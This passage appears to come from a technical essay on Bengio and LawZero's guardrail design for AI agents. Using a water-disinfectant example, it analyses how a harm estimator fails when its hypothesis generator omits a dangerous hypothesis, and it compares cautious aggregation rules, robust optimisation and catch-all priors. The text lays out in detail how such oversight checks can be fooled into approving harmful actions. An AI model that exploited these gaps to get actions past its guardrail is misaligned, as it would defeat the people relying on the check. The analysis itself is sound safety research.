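### Soundness and completeness

Fornasiere and colleagues hold the generator to a lower safety standard than the estimator. They argue that misleading or self-serving arguments do no harm if the estimator can judge them neutrally. They compare the generator to the powerful but untrusted prover in a mathematical proof system, and the estimator to the limited but trustworthy verifier.

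For example, a prover can show that 8,051 is not prime by supplying the factors 83 and 97. The verifier can check them by multiplying, so it doesn't have to trust the prover. A proof system is sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted. It is complete if a competent and willing prover can get every true claim accepted. Completeness therefore depends on the prover's cooperation. If the prover supplies no factors, the verifier has no proof that 8,051 is not prime.

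The estimator can give the guardrail something like soundness. If the generator proposes that the disinfectant coats the pipes with a protective film, the estimator can give that hypothesis a low probability. But if the generator never proposes C, the estimator can't judge it. In the proof system, a missing proof does little damage, because the verifier doesn't accept a claim without one. A guardrail that blocks only the dangers it is shown, however, approves the action when C is missing.

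One could instead require the generator to prove that the action is safe, but that is much harder. A single plausible hypothesis can show that an action might be harmful, while a list of harmless hypotheses proves safety only if it includes every plausible one. Fornasiere and colleagues cite research on debate, in which a second AI has a reason to point out what the first one omitted, but their design doesn't include such an opponent.

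### What the estimator might know anyway

The best reply is that the estimator doesn't need the generator's list. Bengio explained in an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast that the network is trained directly to match the exact posterior's answers to questions in ordinary language. For the disinfectant, that answer is 0.0417, of which C contributes 0.04. The network could learn to give roughly this answer even if nobody wrote C down. If about 4 per cent of the towns in its data found lead after a similar switch, it might learn that pattern without any theory about the crust. Bengio concedes that the network may hold beliefs that it can't express in natural language. Such a belief would be useful here because it would still raise the estimate.

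If the generator proposes only A and B, for example, the answer can also remain after averaging over the generator's statements, because the estimator allows for the possibility that they are false.

| Case | Probability | Harm probability with exact posterior | Harm probability if the estimator knows nothing of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B is true | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
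| Neither is true | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| Average | | 0.0417 | 0.0018 |

This is an improvement on the GFlowNet sampler, which divided C's 5 per cent between A and B. Here the 5 per cent stays in the calculation, and the result depends on the harm probability the estimator assigns to the last case. That probability doesn't have to be very accurate, because anything above about 17 per cent would bring the average over the threshold of 0.01.

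However, if the estimator has learned nothing about C, it may treat the last case as about as harmless as the others. It would then underestimate the probability of harm, and an engineer couldn't see why from the explanation. The explanation lists A and B, which are sensible and have the right probabilities, but the error is in the last case, the only one without a statement to examine.

Whether the estimator learns about C depends partly on the generator. According to Bengio and colleagues, the generator also chooses statements during training, and the estimator learns about unobserved facts by assigning probabilities to those statements. If the generator never proposes C, the estimator gets no direct training on it. They also sketch a two-part training objective, with one part for learning explanations of past data and the other for using those explanations to predict the future. If the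 explanations lack C, the second part could push the harm estimate down towards 0.0018.

An engineer could use the estimator to notice the gap if its direct answer is higher than the stated hypotheses can account for. A direct answer of 0.0417, when the stated hypotheses account for only 0.0017, would suggest that the generator has left out something important. But training is supposed to remove inconsistencies between the system's answers. It could do that by leading the generator to C, or by lowering the direct answer, which would remove the warning while C is still missing.

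Even a perfect direct answer gives only the average probability of harm across hypotheses. The strict rule requires the probability of harm under each plausible hypothesis, so it can't use a hypothesis whose only visible effect is to raise that average slightly.

Bengio also wants the estimator to report how far it trusts its own answers, so that the guardrail can reject questions on which it is unreliable. Bengio's talk in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* makes the stronger claim that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. The 2026 safety argument makes this testable by defining overconfidence. The estimator is overconfident if its answer is within half a chosen margin of 0 or 1 while the exact answer is more than the full margin from the same end. With a margin of 0.02, for example, an answer of 0.0018 is overconfident if the exact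 answer is 0.0417. Bengio and colleagues prove that such cases become rare as training continues, but the proof assumes convergence, which they have not proved.

### The theorem about dangerous estimators

The main theorem in the 2026 safety argument addresses a different worry, that training might accidentally produce an estimator that helps cause a disaster. People first specify a harm and a limit on how much the system may add to the risk of it. An estimator is "dangerous" if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than the limit, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. This risk is calculated from the exact posterior, so omitting a hypothesis with zero prior doesn't make an estimator count as dangerous.

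Bengio and colleagues then group all possible estimators into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the exact posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous estimators in any band when the networks are still random. Let K be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

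P(the estimator is dangerous) ≤ K × R

After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most K times its starting value, and so at most K × R. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at most K × R. If R were one in a million and K were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

Almost everything therefore depends on whether K and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect K to be small because training is consequence invariant and so gives dangerous estimators no advantage. They also require training to give questions about harm a guaranteed share of the weight. Separately, they assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough over the whole period of use, even though small risks add up.

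Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. Its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1 per cent of the estimators in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^-20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

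### One omission can cause thousands of errors

A missing hypothesis can produce the same pattern without any deception. Suppose 100 towns use one guardrail, and each asks it 100 times whether to keep using the disinfectant. If the estimator lacks C, it underestimates the danger all 10,000 times, because the errors have the same cause. If 1 per cent of the estimators in a band lack C, those estimators make all 10,000 errors, and the tiny figure from the chatbot example doesn't apply.

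Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this. Their definition of a dangerous estimator doesn't mention motives, and they include patterns of error that arise from ordinary approximation. In an appendix, they measure coordination by the number of independent errors that harm requires, which could be just one in the disinfectant example. They also warn that dangerous estimators may not be rare if the changes to the network that produce harmful errors hardly affect the loss.

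Leaving out C could easily be such a change. The paper doesn't specify a loss function, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence can illustrate the size of the effect. If the estimator answers 0.0018 when the exact answer is 0.0417, its loss on that question is about 0.09. If one training question in a million concerns the disinfectant, the average loss rises by about 0.00000009, so an estimator without C would usually be in the same band as one with it.

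The argument that K is small has a similar weakness. Consequence invariance means that training doesn't favour an estimator because it is dangerous, but training may still favour the hypotheses that are easiest for the generator to build. If the harmful hypotheses tend to be longer or stranger, training will tend to leave them out, even though the consequences for the town don't influence it. Suppose one in a million random networks in some band is dangerous, and after training half the networks in that band are dangerous because they lack C. Then K is at least 500,000, and the theorem can't guarantee a probability of danger below one half.

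The assumptions exclude this outcome only in the sense that K and R can't both be small if it happens. The reasons given for expecting them to be small apply well to many separate errors that happen to align, but much less well to a single omission that affects many answers. Bengio and colleagues reply in another appendix that a systematic misunderstanding would generally conflict with paraphrases, implications and contradictions elsewhere in the data. That is a good reason to expect training to correct some omissions, but it helps less with C, because A and B can explain the plant's old records without contradicting anything.

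For readers who doubt the limit on K, the paper gives a simpler fallback that doesn't use K. If the estimator converges, the guardrail becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This result still requires the estimator to be accurate about C.

### Honest mistakes and missing experiments

The safety argument excludes honest mistakes only if they are "uncoordinated". *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, similarly excludes "one-off honest mistakes". One town's approval of the disinfectant is a mistake of this kind. The case of the 100 towns is harder to classify, because the mistake is honest but the errors are coordinated. The theorem formally covers this case, but gives a useful limit only if K × R is small.

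To handle approximation errors in general, Bengio and colleagues recommend using wider safety margins and refusing to answer when uncertainty is large. They also suggest that future systems could estimate the error in their own risk estimates and use it to adjust the guardrail's threshold. But the disinfectant example would still appear to involve little uncertainty.

Neither the March overview nor the safety argument reports an experiment with the generator and estimator. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment, but it tests whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. The safety argument proposes a test that would train many networks, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. The test could refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim even if it found none.

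Researchers could adapt this test to missed hypotheses by using problems small enough for an exact posterior, such as causal graphs with five variables. They could choose a harm that only one improbable graph predicts, train many estimators, and count how many underestimate its probability. They could also check whether the direct answers do better than the generator's explanations.

The first working guardrail will probably not meet the theorem's conditions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training a network from scratch, which is expensive, and that LawZero would also try fine-tuning existing models, without the guarantees.

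## Can more cautious aggregation make up for missing hypotheses?

A guardrail that may lack hypotheses could try to compensate by being more cautious with the ones it has. In its 2026 safety argument, LawZero recommends wider safety margins for approximation errors in general, and Bengio's strict rule is already more cautious than averaging. The waterworks case shows how well such rules work when the sampler never produces hypothesis C and assigns probabilities of about 0.74 to A and 0.26 to B.

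A more cautious guardrail also blocks more actions that would have done no harm. To measure this effect, suppose the agent proposes 900 routine jobs, such as replacing a pump, none of which would in fact put lead in the water. Their average harm probabilities over A and B are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.01, so there are 300 jobs in each tenfold band. Each job, like the disinfectant, is four times as likely to cause harm under B as under A.

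| Rule | Threshold | Disinfectant's score with C | Score without C | Verdict without C | Harmless jobs blocked without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.0417 | 0.0018 | approve | 0 |
| Largest product of posterior and harm probability | 0.01 | 0.0400 | 0.0011 | approve | 0 |
| Maximum over credible set, α = 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.004 | approve | 105 |
| Maximum over credible set, α = 10^-31 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.004 | approve | 105 |
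| Average, lower threshold | 0.0017 | 0.0417 | 0.0018 | block | 231 |
| Average multiplied by six | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0107 | block | 233 |

The rule from Proposition 3.3, which uses the product only to select a hypothesis, selects B and gives 0.004. The strict rule blocks 105 harmless jobs and still approves the disinfectant, however small α is.

### A limit on every weighting

The first four rules fail for the same reason. Take any rule whose output lies between the lowest and the highest harm probability among the represented hypotheses. For the disinfectant these are 0.001 and 0.004, so the output cannot exceed 0.004. Any weighted average is such a rule, whatever its weights, as long as they are non-negative and add up to one:

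w(A) × 0.001 + w(B) × 0.004 ≤ [w(A) + w(B)] × 0.004 = 0.004

The limit therefore applies to medians, percentiles, the average of the worst tenth, and weights that favour alarming hypotheses. At a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail approves the disinfectant under all of them. C's harm probability doesn't appear in the argument, so the limit would be the same even if C predicted that everyone in town would die.

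The last two rules in the table get past the limit. They are equivalent, because multiplying the average by six has the same effect as dividing the threshold by six. But I chose both figures already knowing the answer.

In practice, whoever sets the threshold doesn't know about C. Suppose the disinfectant had looked a hundred times safer under A and B, with harm probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.00004. To block it, the threshold would have to fall below 0.000018, and the guardrail would then also block 824 of the 900 harmless jobs. No threshold above zero is low enough for every case, because an action can have an arbitrarily low harm probability under A and B and still be deadly under C.

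A harmless job may also have the same harm probabilities under A and B as the disinfectant. Any rule that uses only these probabilities and the hypotheses' weights must either approve both or block both.

### Distributions near the sampler's

A more refined approach, distributionally robust optimisation, treats the sampler's distribution q as only roughly right and judges each action by the worst distribution close to q. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must decide how many copies to order while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The set of distributions considered is called the ambiguity set. Often it is a "ball" containing every distribution within a chosen radius of a reference distribution, which here is q. Whether the method can make up for missing hypotheses depends on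 how distance from q is measured.

The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average log ratio whose value depends on which distribution the average is taken over. When that is an alternative distribution P, the divergence is written KL(P, q) and is infinite if P gives C any probability and q gives it none. A ball of any finite radius therefore contains only different mixtures of A and B, and its worst case cannot exceed 0.004. An earlier review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), uses "suppress" for cutting a scenario's probability to zero and "pop" for raising it from zero. A ball defined by KL(P, q) can suppress scenarios but cannot pop them.

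A sampler that produced C once in a billion draws would not have quite this problem, because a ball of radius 0.84 would then include the exact posterior. But if a guardrail builds its ball from a thousand draws, C will almost certainly not be among them.

The other direction, KL(q, P), averages over the sampler's distribution and does allow new hypotheses. Let P give a probability of ε to some unseen hypothesis and shrink A and B in proportion. The ratio q(h) / P(h) is then 1 / (1 − ε) for both, so the divergence is −log(1 − ε), and a ball of radius r has room for

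ε = 1 − exp(−r)

Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation*, proved that this is the most any unseen point can receive, and that this maximum is the same for every unseen point. They wanted to estimate how probable a new observation is, and they regarded the identical maximum as a defect.

It is a defect in a guardrail too. With a radius of 0.051, the unseen hypothesis can have a probability of 0.05, which is the probability C should have. If that hypothesis predicts certain harm, the disinfectant scores 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0018, or about 0.052, and the guardrail blocks it. But a pump replacement with no risk under A or B scores 0.05, so the guardrail also blocks all 900 harmless jobs. For any action to pass, the radius must be below about 0.01. A radius of 0.009 has almost the same effect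 as averaging with a threshold of 0.00105, which blocks 294 of the jobs. The ball acts as an unlabelled catch-all that adds nearly the same risk to every action.

Balls based on total variation have the same weakness. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so a radius of 0.05 lets 5 per cent of the probability move to any hypothesis.

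According to the 2024 survey, balls in the KL(q, P) direction provably give the least conservative confidence limits of a certain kind when the data are independent draws from the unknown distribution. For the guardrail, the unknown distribution is the exact posterior, but the draws come from the sampler. There is also a problem when hypotheses vary continuously, for example in the speed at which the crust dissolves. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite set of samples then contains the true distribution with probability zero, according to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015).

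That paper uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which multiplies the amount of probability moved by the distance it moves. Someone must first decide how far apart the hypotheses are. Suppose the distance is the difference in the share of crust lost, which is 0 under A, 0.1 under B and 1 under C. A ball of radius 0.045 then allows a probability of 0.05 to move from B to C, since 0.05 × 0.9 is 0.045. The disinfectant's worst-case score is 0.0416, and the guardrail blocks it. If the routine jobs are no more dangerous under C than under B, the guardrail blocks only 73 of them with the same ball, fewer than under the strict rule.

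This is the best result so far, but it depends mostly on the choice of distance. Whoever defined the scale had to think of a crust that dissolves completely, and the guardrail had to work out what that would do to the tap water. If the chosen distance put C 20 units away from the others, the score would be about 0.0036 and the guardrail would allow the disinfectant. A distance over all computer programs has the opposite problem. Programs that predict disaster after the next action can be only a short edit away from A, and if the ball includes them, the guardrail blocks every action.

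### Overlapping hypotheses and ensembles

Caution does help if a represented hypothesis partly overlaps with the missing one. Suppose B predicted heavier wear, with a harm probability of 0.02 for the disinfectant. Without C, the average would be 0.006, so averaging would approve the action, but the strict rule would block it because the maximum would be 0.02. B would still understate the danger by a factor of 40. Harms that come in degrees probably often have milder versions that a sampler can find, and for those the strict rule is worth some lost work. The strict rule doesn't help in this way if the danger comes from a mechanism that no represented hypothesis resembles.

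An ensemble of separately trained samplers might also help, since one may find a hypothesis that another misses. The guardrail could block an action if any sampler's risk estimate is too high. If each of five samplers has a 10 per cent chance of missing C and their failures are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. But suppose nine in ten of these failures have a shared cause, such as C taking many improbable steps to build. Then all five miss C and rate the disinfectant as safe about 9 per cent of the time.

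An ensemble is useful only if its members tend to disagree where they are wrong, and hypothesis generators often don't. Younis and colleagues warn about GFlowNets that settle on the same modes. In the logic task that Chen and colleagues set, an ensemble of their seven language models would have shown no disagreement about the complex formulas that all seven missed. The logic task is indirect evidence, because it had no harm estimates to compare.

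Ordinary ensembles are weaker still, because each network tends to settle on one explanation. Even if training produced each explanation with exactly its posterior probability, there would be a 77 per cent chance that none of five networks had learned C. An ensemble would need 59 networks to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem about avoiding dangers that nobody has specified. Their idealised agent learns from rewards and weighs a finite or infinite list of models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction β of the posterior, then follows the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. They call the agent 95 per cent pessimistic when β = 0.95.

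An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

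The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, for example the agent's taking an action that will put lead in the water. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here w is the prior of the true model, and c is explained by the proof. For each event E, imagine a copy of the true model that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the copy's posterior remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's. The true model's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, by the same argument as in Proposition 4.2. If β is close enough to one, the copy therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

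If w is 0.25 and c is 0.01, β must be at least 0.99975 for 90 per cent assurance. If the true model takes 100 bits to describe, 1 − β must be around 10^-33. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time and use the resulting posterior as its new prior, which might make w quite large.

Nobody has to think of the event or define it as bad, which is what a guardrail without C needs. But the proof depends on the list containing, for every E that matters, the copy that goes wrong after E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain time and memory limits, and by considering only events that a program can recognise within similar limits. The pessimism therefore uses coverage that the construction already provides. A sampler would have to produce the copies itself. There is one for every possible event, each with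 only a small share of the true model's probability, and a sampler is most likely to miss hypotheses of this kind. If it produces only A and B, 99.975 per cent of its draws are still A and B. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only for very simple lists of models, and hope that approximations will keep some of its safety.

The theorem also applies to good events that have never happened, such as the first use of a better filter. The agent leaves these to the mentor, so the town gets its filter only if the mentor thinks of it or the agent becomes less pessimistic. The mentor could also choose the disinfectant if no one at the plant knows about the crust. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which an extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good. A guardrail with no mentor can only block actions, and in the bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the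 guardrail blocked almost everything when it used the most inclusive credible sets.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

All these methods assume that each hypothesis gives an exact probability of harm. Imprecise probability, which the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley helped to develop, drops this assumption. It represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions (called a credal set if closed and convex) and evaluates each choice under the worst distribution in the set. An engineer could say that the chance of lead is between 0.001 and 0.3, and a cautious guardrail would use 0.3.

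Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, extends this idea to agents that learn. It is mainly meant to handle cases where the truth is outside the agent's list of hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates it with a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A powerful predictor chooses the question and, whenever possible, picks one the agent will get wrong. The agent therefore wins only when it would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, so betting loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. A Bayesian agent that assumes the choice of question is unrelated to its answers keeps betting. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way the predictor might choose and declines because any bet loses money in the worst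 case.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which nothing carries over from one decision to the next. Each element of its belief combines a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant b, and values a plan with return f at

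λ × (average of f under μ) + b

The agent uses the lowest such value. After an observation, the constant records the return from possibilities the observation has ruled out, so that the agent's later choices stay consistent with its original plan. Ordinary credal sets have no such constant. The agent can average hypotheses when it has sensible weights for them, or take the worst case when it has none. In a test without such weights, its worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward) was lower than the classical agents'.

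For the waterworks, the worst case over A and B is still 0.004, so infra-Bayesianism helps only if some hypothesis is itself imprecise. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that make a prediction about one recommended action in each situation and allow any result for the others. A waterworks version could predict the effects of chemicals the plant has used before and leave the effects of new ones open. The worst case for the disinfectant would then be certain harm, so the guardrail would block it even though nobody has thought of C. It could still approve the pump replacements.

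A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questions how often a truth outside the list is a problem, because an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to calculate its predictions. The commenter gives the example of two candidate functions of a network that are both hard to compute in general, but that a single well-chosen query can tell apart. One reply is that such cases are contrived, and that no list of hypotheses that people could specify and an agent could learn from would contain an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right about the universe, but the more immediate obstacle for a guardrail is the sampler, which also has to produce the imprecise hypothesis and could miss it as easily as it missed C.

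Someone could add that hypothesis by hand and decide how far its predictions extend. If they cover only chemicals the plant has already used, the guardrail blocks every new disinfectant, including harmless ones. The town can tolerate this while the old disinfectant is available. If the supplier closes, the town has to choose between untreated water and a weaker guardrail.

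## Can probability be reserved for hypotheses nobody has stated?

A guardrail could treat its list of hypotheses as incomplete and set aside some probability for whatever is missing. It would give that probability to one further hypothesis, that none of the listed ones is true, which philosophers call the catch-all. The philosopher Abner Shimony named the catch-all and proposed it in 1970 as a way for Bayesians to keep an open mind. For a waterworks guardrail with only hypotheses A and B, the catch-all is "neither A nor B", which includes C.

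*The "catch-all" factor* (2015) includes a 1962 discussion in which the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. The reply was that one can add "something else" to the list, and that this works if "something else" is rather improbable.

But it is hard to know how improbable the catch-all is. Bayes's theorem requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data, and the catch-all doesn't give one. Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of that probability in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*. The catch-all includes every theory that scientists have yet to think of, so estimating how well it predicts the data means guessing the future history of science.

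Suppose the catch-all in the waterworks case has a prior of 0.25, the same as C. If the unlisted hypotheses together predict the plant's records as well as C does, the catch-all's posterior is 0.05. If they predict the records as well as A does, the posterior is 0.27, and if they do a hundred times better than C, it is 0.84. We can't tell from the records which figure is right, because nobody has said what the unlisted hypotheses predict.

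Salmon's solution is to compare only the listed theories. Dividing the posterior of A by that of B gives (0.50 × 7) / (0.25 × 5), or 2.8, whatever the catch-all predicts. This suits scientists who have to choose between two theories, but it doesn't show whether either is true. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) describes the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of waves or particles, and says both theories of the time faced difficulties they couldn't overcome. A guardrail needs the probability of harm itself, which the ratio can't provide, because it is 2.8 whether A and B share 95 per cent of the probability or 5 per cent.

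### When someone states a new hypothesis

Suppose an engineer at the waterworks thinks of C after the guardrail has weighed A and B. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't give C any probability, because C wasn't on the list. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. John Earman described the catch-all as a "well" from which each new theory draws its initial probability. He wasn't satisfied with this, partly because later theories would get less and less. If the well held 0.10 and each new theory received half of what was left, the tenth would start with about 0.0001.

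In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) turned the idea into a procedure they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant, and all five tests are positive for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, that the kitchen is clean and each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection, or that it is careless and the chance is 20 per cent. Five positives have a probability of 10^-10 under the first and 0.00032 under the second, so with equal priors she is 99.99997 per cent sure that the kitchen is careless. Then she realises that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, whose probability falls to about 0.03 per cent.

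The procedure has two modes. In the "silent" mode, the inspector calculates as usual, but treats every probability as conditional on the truth being on her list. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she switches to the "vocal" mode. She gives the catch-all an unspecified prior, assigns part of it to the new hypothesis, and works out how probable the old evidence is under that hypothesis. She then reduces the old hypotheses' posteriors by the same proportion to make room for the new one. At the waterworks, stating C with its original prior and likelihood gives it a posterior of 0.05. A falls from 0.737 to 0.70 and B from 0.263 to 0.25, so their ratio is still 2.8.

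Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid Earman's worry that the probability reserved for unstated hypotheses will keep shrinking by never giving the catch-all a number, and they concede that the worry returns if someone does. They also accept that their method yields only conditional beliefs, but a guardrail needs an unconditional probability to compare with a threshold. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their method also loses the usual guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, because people could endlessly add false hypotheses made to fit the old data. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for data that arrived before anyone stated it.

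Economists reached a similar rule from the theory of choice. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) defines a possible state of the world as a complete list of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act raises it to eight by splitting each old state in two. People can also discover that a known act can lead to a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Hypothesis C is a discovery of this kind, because the town already knows about the disinfectant and lead.

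Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how people rank bets that differ only on the old states. They prove that the old states must then keep their relative probabilities, so each loses the same fraction of its probability to the new states. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which rules states out and shares their probability among the rest.

The rule keeps the ratio between the probabilities of A and B fixed when C is added, but it doesn't determine how much probability C gets. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply priors either. Even the fixed ratio may be wrong for the waterworks, because an engineer who learns that the chemical could dissolve the crust may also consider slight wear more likely, which would raise the probability of B relative to A. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) proposes a more general rule, but finds that it puts almost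 no constraint on the new probabilities when the discovery adds a new dimension to the description of the world.

Bengio's prior over all computer programs avoids the problem in theory. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a "new" hypothesis under such a prior receives the probability it should have had all along. But this doesn't help a guardrail whose sampler misses C, because the guardrail has to decide about the disinfectant before anyone states C.

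### A fixed reserve

Let e be the probability that the guardrail reserves for the catch-all. The total risk of an action is then

(1 − e) × represented risk + e × unknown risk

where the represented risk is the average harm probability over the listed hypotheses, and the unknown risk is the harm probability if none of them is true. For the disinfectant, the represented risk is 0.0018. The most cautious choice is to set the unknown risk to 1 for every action. The table shows the effect on the disinfectant and on the 900 harmless jobs from the comparison of aggregation rules, with the threshold still at 0.01.

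| Reserve e | Unknown risk | Disinfectant's total risk | Verdict | Harmless jobs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.0018 | approve | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.0068 | approve | 90 |
| 0.009 | 1 | 0.0108 | block | 299 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0517 | block | 900 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0067 | approve | 84 |

A reserve of 0.05 is correct here because it equals C's posterior, but it blocks every action if unstated hypotheses are assigned a risk of 1. A reserve of 0.005 is equivalent to lowering the threshold for the represented risk from 0.01 to about 0.005. Like the divergence balls that let probability move to unseen hypotheses, the reserve adds the same amount to every action's estimated risk, so it never changes how the guardrail ranks them.

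The problem is worse under the strict rule. If the catch-all is in the credible set and its harm probability is above the threshold, the guardrail blocks every action; if its harm probability is lower, the catch-all never blocks an action by itself.

The unknown risk therefore has to differ between actions. If C is the only missing hypothesis, the unknown risk should be 0.80 for the disinfectant and close to zero for most pump replacements.

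### Novelty, reversibility and scale

Novelty is an obvious guide to the unknown risk, because actions that people have often taken without harm are less likely to have hidden dangers. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the probability of harm after n harmless uses at 1/(n + 2). Suppose the guardrail uses this as the unknown risk and keeps e at 0.05. For a new disinfectant, the unknown risk is 0.5 and the total risk is 0.027, so the guardrail blocks it. For a kind of pump replacement the plant has done 300 times without harm, the reserve adds less than 0.0002 to the total.

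The town could then test the chemical on a disconnected length of old pipe. After five harmless trials, the total falls below 0.01 and the guardrail approves the switch. Approval would be reasonable because, if C were true and each trial had an independent 80 per cent chance of releasing lead, the probability of five harmless results would be only 0.03 per cent.

This is much better than a fixed reserve, but someone has to decide which past actions count as the same action. If the guardrail classes the switch as "adding disinfectant", which the plant has done on 10,000 days, the unknown risk is 0.0001 and the guardrail approves the switch without a trial. If the description includes today's date, every action is new. To choose the right description, an engineer has to suspect that the choice of disinfectant affects the pipes, which is already part of hypothesis C.

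The sampler can't estimate by itself how likely new hypotheses are. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers someone who draws objects one at a time and may draw a kind they have never seen. When that happens, reverse Bayesianism keeps the relative probabilities of the familiar kinds unchanged. But a sampler that draws only A and B never produces a new kind, so an estimate based on its draws would make new hypotheses look less likely the longer it ran.

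A guardrail might reserve less probability for actions that people can undo. But whether it classes an action as reversible also depends on the hypotheses it has. Under A and B, the town can go back to the old disinfectant with little or no damage done. Under C, the crust has dissolved, and going back doesn't restore it. A guardrail with only A and B would therefore class the switch as reversible and reserve too little probability for it.

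The scale of an action is easier to measure, since the plant's operators know how many people drink its water. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. If the threshold fell to 0.0001 for anything that affects the whole town, the guardrail would block the disinfectant, but it would also block 600 of the 900 harmless jobs if those affected the whole town too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the objection that such a principle could prohibit almost anything if someone claims a large enough disaster. Part of its answer is to look at the credibility of whoever raises the concern, which is impossible for C if nobody has thought of it.

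Dividing the catch-all more finely might work better. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) estimates how strongly physicists should believe two families of theories. For each piece of evidence that those theories could explain, it adds the hypothesis that some other new theory explains that evidence. A waterworks version could have one catch-all for unlisted effects of chemicals on pipes and another for unlisted effects on bacteria. If the first has a probability of 0.05, and any new chemical has a 0.5 probability of causing harm under it, the disinfectant's total is again 0.027, while the total for pump replacements hardly changes. Someone still has to supply both numbers and know that the pipes need a separate catch-all.

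### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Risk analysts have tried to find such numbers for disasters that have never happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A here means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

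P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

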